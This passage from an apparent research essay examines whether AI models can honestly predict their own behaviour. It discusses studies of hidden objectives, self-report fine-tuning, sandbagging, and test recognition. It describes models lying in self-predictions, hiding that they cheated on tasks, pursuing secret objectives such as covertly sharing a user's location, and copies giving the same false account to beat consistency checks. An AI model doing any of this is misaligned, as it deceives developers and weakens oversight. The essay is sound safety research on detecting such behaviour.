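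In separate conversations, a simulated user asked which of two recipients to donate to. The models' advice correlated with their own preferences at 0.94 to 0.98. When the models had to divide $100,000 among the recipients, the correlations were 0.80 to 0.91. They also refused to give advice more often when it concerned recipients they liked less (0.57 to 0.83).

The advice is a weaker test than it appears from the results, because "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I give to?" are nearly the same question. The prompt also described the decision as subjective, which may have encouraged the model to use its own preferences.

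The link weakened when the preferred recipient would benefit only if the model did a task well. The models answered reading-comprehension questions for a user who would donate the winnings. Two models were more accurate when the money would go to recipients they preferred, one tended the opposite way, and two showed no relationship. The differences were tiny. One of the first two answered 88.9% of questions correctly for its least preferred recipients and 89.5% for its most preferred. The researchers found no effect on harder tasks with tools, but they tested only ten recipients per model and say they could have missed a small effect.

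*Value Leakage* (2026) reports that models' persistence in a tool-use task did depend on who would receive the resulting donation. Both results could be right, because a model might keep trying longer for a cause it favors without answering any single question more accurately.

The refusals in Slama and colleagues' study show how a pattern of choices can reveal more than an explanation. One model refused to answer reading questions more often when the money would go to recipients it liked less. For those recipients, it was also more likely to say that answering would be cheating, although the task was the same for every recipient. Someone who read a single refusal would have learned only about a rule against cheating, and would have had to compare refusals across recipients to find the preference.

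### How much of the gap comes from the questions

Other studies compare the values a model endorses with the choices it makes in detailed situations. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) proposed a formal measure of this difference but had to leave out Claude, one of its three models, because Claude's answers to the general questions were too neutral to show a consistent stated preference.

That exclusion is important. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models to compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, and then to choose what to do in 3,000 dilemmas. When models had to pick a side in both parts, the value rankings from the two parts often disagreed. For the largest Llama 3.1 model, the correlation was about 0.2. It rose to about 0.7 when the model could answer "equal" or "depends" to the general questions and the researchers counted only its definite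 answers. But when models could also give neutral answers to the dilemmas, the correlations for many fell to zero or below, because few definite choices remained.

A model's knowledge of its values can therefore seem good or poor depending on the answers it is allowed to give. A developer who asks for predictions should let the assistant say "it depends", because a forced answer may turn near-indifference into an apparent preference. But the assistant will either mention the refunds to the proud user or not, so if it predicts "it depends" almost every time, the developer should describe the situation in more detail or ask how often it would mention them.

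Careful measurement doesn't remove every mismatch between a model's answers and its behavior. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fitted preferences to models' answers and used them to predict outcomes in games. It looked only at the final round, where a model has no later moves to plan for, so poor planning couldn't explain a wrong prediction. The predictions were most consistently wrong about the money the model won for itself. This is worrying because self-interest is one of the things developers would most like to detect.

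Self-predictions avoid part of this problem, because "Would you mention the refunds?" is a question about behavior. But if the developer concludes from the answers that the assistant seeks approval, that conclusion also has to hold outside conversations about spreadsheets. The evidence supports extending it to similar choices, such as what feedback to give on a business plan, but the developer should test it in very different situations before applying it to them. For example, the developer could check whether the assistant tends to leave out its mistakes when it reports on its own work to a manager, as an approval-seeker should.

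### The missing experiment

With some additions, the experiment that would test self-prediction in new situations could also show whether the predictions reveal a goal.

1. Write training examples in which solving the problem and winning approval always lead to the same rewarded answer. Train a reference model for each goal, and check that both earn the same reward on these examples.
2. Train 40 copies of one model, changing only the random start and the order of the examples. Test a few extra copies first to make sure that both goals appear.
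3. Before running any of the 40 on a discriminating scenario, record its predictions for 200 of them. Also ask it the generic-subject questions, and ask it to name its goal.
4. Collect predictions about each copy from the other copies and from a strong model that has all the training examples and records of the copy's ordinary work.
5. Give analysts only the copy's predictions, and have them infer its goal.
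6. Run every copy on the 200 scenarios. Then run it on a separate set of tasks, different in kind, to establish which goal it has.

The separate tasks prevent a circular result. If the researchers used the same 200 scenarios both to check the predictions and to define the goal, accurate predictions would reveal the "goal" by definition.

The experiment would produce 8,000 predictions but only 40 learned goals, so the researchers would have to count copies rather than predictions when judging the analysts' success. If 20 copies had each goal, an analyst who flipped a coin for each copy would get 27 or more right only about 2% of the time. Four copies would be too few to show much, however many questions they answered.

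| Result | What it would support |
| --- | --- |
| Both kinds of copy predict their own choices, and the observer with the training data cannot | Models have special knowledge of their own behavior |
| All copies make much the same predictions, which match their answers about AI agents in general | Self-predictions describe AI assistants in general |
| Predictions fail, but copies trained to report their goals name them correctly | Direct reports can work after training |
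| Predictions succeed, but analysts cannot infer the goals | Self-prediction can find risky situations but not the goals behind them |
| The observer with the training data predicts each copy's choices | The records or examples gave the goal away, so the test needs better ones |

The third result needs an extra stage. Once the researchers know which goal each copy has, they can train an introspection adapter on half of the copies and test it on the rest. The copies would be models with known goals that nobody deliberately gave them, which earlier adapter studies lacked.

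The other copies would also help to answer the similarity objection. A copy that learned to seek approval should predict another approval-seeker well, perhaps as well as that copy predicts itself. That wouldn't count against the method, because the developers want to detect the goal, and the two copies share it. The important comparison is with copies that learned the other goal. If those copies predict an approval-seeker as well as it predicts itself, its self-predictions contain no information about what it learned.

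The gambling models that Betley and colleagues trained come closest to this design. But copies trained on the same examples all learned the same habit, some more strongly than others. The missing experiment requires copies that learn different things from the same examples.

If the approval-seeking copies predict that they will mention the refunds but then don't, the result would be hard to interpret. They may be unable to predict their own behavior, or they may be giving the more flattering answer.

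## Would the predictions be honest?

Suppose the assistant predicts that it would tell the proud user about the double-counted refunds, but when the developer runs the scenario, the assistant praises the spreadsheet and fixes the colors without mentioning the refunds. The prediction was false, but the assistant didn't necessarily lie.

A model that wrongly predicts its own behavior may not have known what it would do. It may have a learned habit of describing itself favorably, like a job applicant who says "I always double-check my work" without trying to remember whether that's true. Or it may have expected to act differently and lied so that the developer wouldn't find out. All three causes can produce the same false answer, but better self-knowledge would fix only the first, and it could make deliberate concealment more effective.

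### Evidence of a habit

Habit is the explanation with the most evidence. Models predict lower rates of bad behavior for themselves than for AI agents in general, and a list experiment designed to let them indirectly admit to more revealed no hidden knowledge. Blandfort and Pawar also asked six smaller models about one another by name. On the forbidden-tool test, each model gave the same flat denial for all six, including models from rival companies. Self-protection wouldn't easily explain denials about competitors, so this looks more like a habit of speaking well of any named AI system.

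One Llama model was an exception. When the researchers asked in slang and added that models do this all the time, it gave rates above zero in 9 of 23 conditions instead of denying everything, and its answers correlated with its behavior at about +0.47. That model seems to have had some usable information that it left out of its answers to the formal question. The same wording didn't work on the other models tested. Across all the rewordings, pushing models to admit more made their predictions track their behavior less well.

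Models also leave out unflattering facts about what they have already done. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a post from the AI safety group Redwood Research, reports that AIs working on very difficult tasks often cheat and don't make this clear in their output. AIs that continue the work often fail to mention the cheating, even to a user who would obviously want to know. The author suspects this is partly because the later AI is misaligned and partly because the earlier write-up has convinced it that the work is sound. If so, the omission comes from both concealment and ignorance. The post describes one person's experience and doesn't measure how often this happens.

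### When a model has a reason to hide its goal

A proxy goal doesn't by itself give a model a reason to lie. If the CoinRun agent could talk, denying that it runs to the wall wouldn't help it get there. It would have a reason to lie only if it understood that its developers want something else and would retrain it if they found out.

The approval-seeking assistant has a more immediate motive to give dishonest predictions, because it also wants to please the developer asking the question. A model with a different proxy goal might be completely candid.

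Developers could also create a motive by accident. *Will misaligned AIs know that they’re misaligned?* considers what might happen if people told a model about its misalignment. The model might pursue its goal more coherently, or it might lose its incentive to pretend to be aligned and do less useful work. People might also be able to offer it a deal that benefits both sides. A developer who shows the assistant its failed predictions and asks it to explain them gives it some of this information, so it would be safer to collect all the predictions first.

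### What a check can catch

An assistant that lies about wanting to solve users' problems is unlikely to be caught. But if it predicts that it would tell this user about the refunds, it has to mention them when the developer runs the scenario, or the developer will record the prediction as wrong.

Suppose 20% of the assistant's predictions are deliberately false, and the developer checks ten chosen at random. The chance that all ten are truthful is 0.8^10, or about 11%, so the developer has an 89% chance of finding at least one false prediction. If only 2% were false, that chance would fall to 18%, and the developer would need 114 checks to raise it to 90%. Ten correct predictions are therefore weak reassurance. An assistant that gave false answers 26% of the time would still pass all ten checks about one time in twenty.

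An assistant can make a false prediction without lying. An honest assistant whose predictions are wrong 25% of the time has a 94% chance of missing at least one in ten. The developer needs to check whether the errors mostly make the assistant look better than it is.

Even counting flattering and unflattering prediction errors can mislead. Suppose the assistant keeps quiet about the error in 180 of 200 scenarios and mentions it in 20. The table compares an honest assistant whose predictions are wrong a quarter of the time with one that has the same self-knowledge but, in one in five cases where it expects to keep quiet, says it will mention the error.

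| What the assistant did | Scenarios | Wrong predictions, honest | Wrong predictions, concealing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kept quiet | 180 | 45 (25%) | 72 (40%) |
| Mentioned the error | 20 | 5 (25%) | 4 (20%) |

The honest assistant makes nine flattering errors for every unflattering one because it keeps quiet so often. Its error rate is the same in both rows, but the concealing assistant is wrong twice as often when it keeps quiet as when it speaks up. One of the concealing assistant's lies came true, so it has four errors in the second row instead of five. The difference between its two error rates is only about two standard errors, so the developer would want more scenarios in which the assistant speaks up.

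A habit of favorable self-description would leave the same pattern, and so would the assistant's honest but mistaken belief that it always points out errors. To test for concealment, the developer could run every scenario but tell the assistant this beforehand in only a random half of the questions. An assistant that is hiding something should give false, flattering answers more often when it doesn't expect a check, while a habit would probably depend less on the warning. The test isn't perfect, because a warning might also make an honest assistant think harder.

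The 89% figure also assumes that the false predictions are spread evenly over the scenarios. Suppose the developer collects 1,000 predictions but can run only 800 of the scenarios. The developer most needs the predictions for the other 200, such as the one with the hospital's alarms. If the assistant lies about all of those 200 and none of the 800, 20% of its predictions are still false, but the developer will find no false predictions in the 800 checks and will have no assurance about the rest.

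A model that recognizes a test could also predict that it will behave well and then do so only because it is being tested. Blandfort and Pawar acknowledge that their method can't detect this, so the frontier models that never misbehaved in some tests may have noticed that they were being tested. In that case, the prediction would match the behavior, but neither would show how the model acts with real users.

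### Training a model to confess

If a model withholds unflattering information about itself, training might make it more likely to report it. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained GPT-4.1 to make factual mistakes and then admit them, a method they call self-report fine-tuning.

The researchers wrote 385 high-school questions and used each one in two conversations. The assistant gave a correct answer in one and a false one in the other. The user then asked whether the answer was true, and the assistant always replied honestly. These 770 short conversations contained no secret goals and no instructions to hide anything.

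The researchers then gave the model longer tasks. In each one, the model was instructed to pursue a hidden objective and keep it confidential. For example, a travel assistant organized a day trip while secretly sharing the user's location with an outside email address. Another booked only American Airlines flights, even though they cost far more. After each task, the researchers questioned the model about its objectives.

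| Measure | GPT-4.1 | After self-report fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detecting a hidden objective (F1 score) | 0 | 0.98 |
| Details of the objective revealed | 0% | 28% to 100%, depending on the task |

The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the model admits most of its hidden objectives and rarely claims one it doesn't have. The trained model made such false claims 0% to 1% of the time. To measure how much detail it revealed, the researchers divided each objective into three parts, one of which might be that the location sharing would never stop. They counted a part as revealed if it came up in at least five of ten repeated interrogations. Ordinary GPT-4.1 revealed nothing, even when the researchers inserted an earlier reply in which it seemed to confess.

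The researchers also gave the model an innocent cover story to use if it let slip that it had a second objective. In three of the four tasks, it still revealed as much of the real objective as before. Questions about harm worked less well than direct questions about a hidden objective, partly because some objectives weren't obviously harmful. Li, Phuong and Tan also suspect that models are more reluctant to call themselves "harmful" than "non-compliant", which would fit a learned habit of describing themselves favorably.

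These effects are large for so little training, but they may not all come from greater honesty. The training also reduced how often GPT-4.1 followed its system instructions when a user's instructions conflicted with them, from 72% to 61%. Confessing meant disobeying an instruction to keep a secret, so some confessions may reflect weaker obedience. The researchers think weaker obedience contributed but probably wasn't the main cause. A proxy goal learned in training usually comes with no instruction to hide it, so weaker obedience wouldn't help reveal it.

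The more important difference is that GPT-4.1 could read its hidden objective in its instructions. In another experiment, the researchers left the model that did the task untrained and had a trained copy answer questions about the record. The copy revealed less, but still did much better than ordinary GPT-4.1. It hadn't done the task, so it must have found the objective in the text. An assistant that learned to seek approval over thousands of training examples has no text that states this goal.

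Another experiment suggests that the method can't reveal a goal the model doesn't know it has. The researchers picked very hard questions that GPT-4.1 consistently got wrong, usually with the same wrong answer. The later confessions mostly disappeared when they trained it to call that answer false, which was correct but contradicted its belief, and largely returned when they trained it to call the answer true. The method seems to bring a model's statements closer to its beliefs, whether or not those beliefs are correct. An assistant that sincerely but mistakenly believes it would mention the refunds would keep saying so.

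Li, Phuong and Tan acknowledge that their method requires a model that can put its objective into words, and that the results might not extend to objectives acquired in training. The method could still help separate ignorance from the other two explanations. A developer could collect the assistant's predictions, train a copy of the assistant to admit factual errors, and ask the copy the same questions. If the copy correctly predicted that the assistant would keep quiet in many more scenarios, without wrongly predicting silence more often in scenarios where it speaks up, the assistant had probably known more than it reported. If the copy's predictions were no different, the assistant might not have known, or the training might not have affected this kind of answer.

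### When copies tell the same story

Developers can check a model's honesty by asking copies of it about the same matter in separate conversations, because liars who can't communicate tend to contradict one another. Binder and colleagues worry that better self-knowledge would weaken this method. A copy that can accurately predict its own answers can also work out what another copy would say, because the two share the same network. The copies could then give the same false account without communicating. This ability could also help them underperform consistently on tests of what they can do.

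This creates a conflict for anyone who wants to train models to predict themselves, since the same skill could help a dishonest model give consistent false answers. In the experiments so far, the training didn't have this effect. Binder and colleagues tested their models on a task in which copies have to settle on the same answer without communicating. GPT-4o scored 0 after self-prediction training and −0.05 without it, and the researchers consider both scores low. They say this doesn't rule out an effect in the future. GPT-4o is also an old model, so the result is weak evidence about more capable ones.

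Agreement among predictions is not strong evidence of honesty, even without coordination. Blandfort and Pawar split each model's repeated predictions in half and found that the two halves correlated at 0.8 to 0.95. The models were therefore consistent, but their bare self-reports barely tracked their behavior.

Running the scenario is a better check on a prediction that all the copies share. If every copy says it would mention the refunds, any copy that then fails to mention them has predicted wrongly. But when nobody can run the scenario, the developer may have little evidence except whether the copies agree, and copies that share a false belief, a flattering habit or a lie would all agree.
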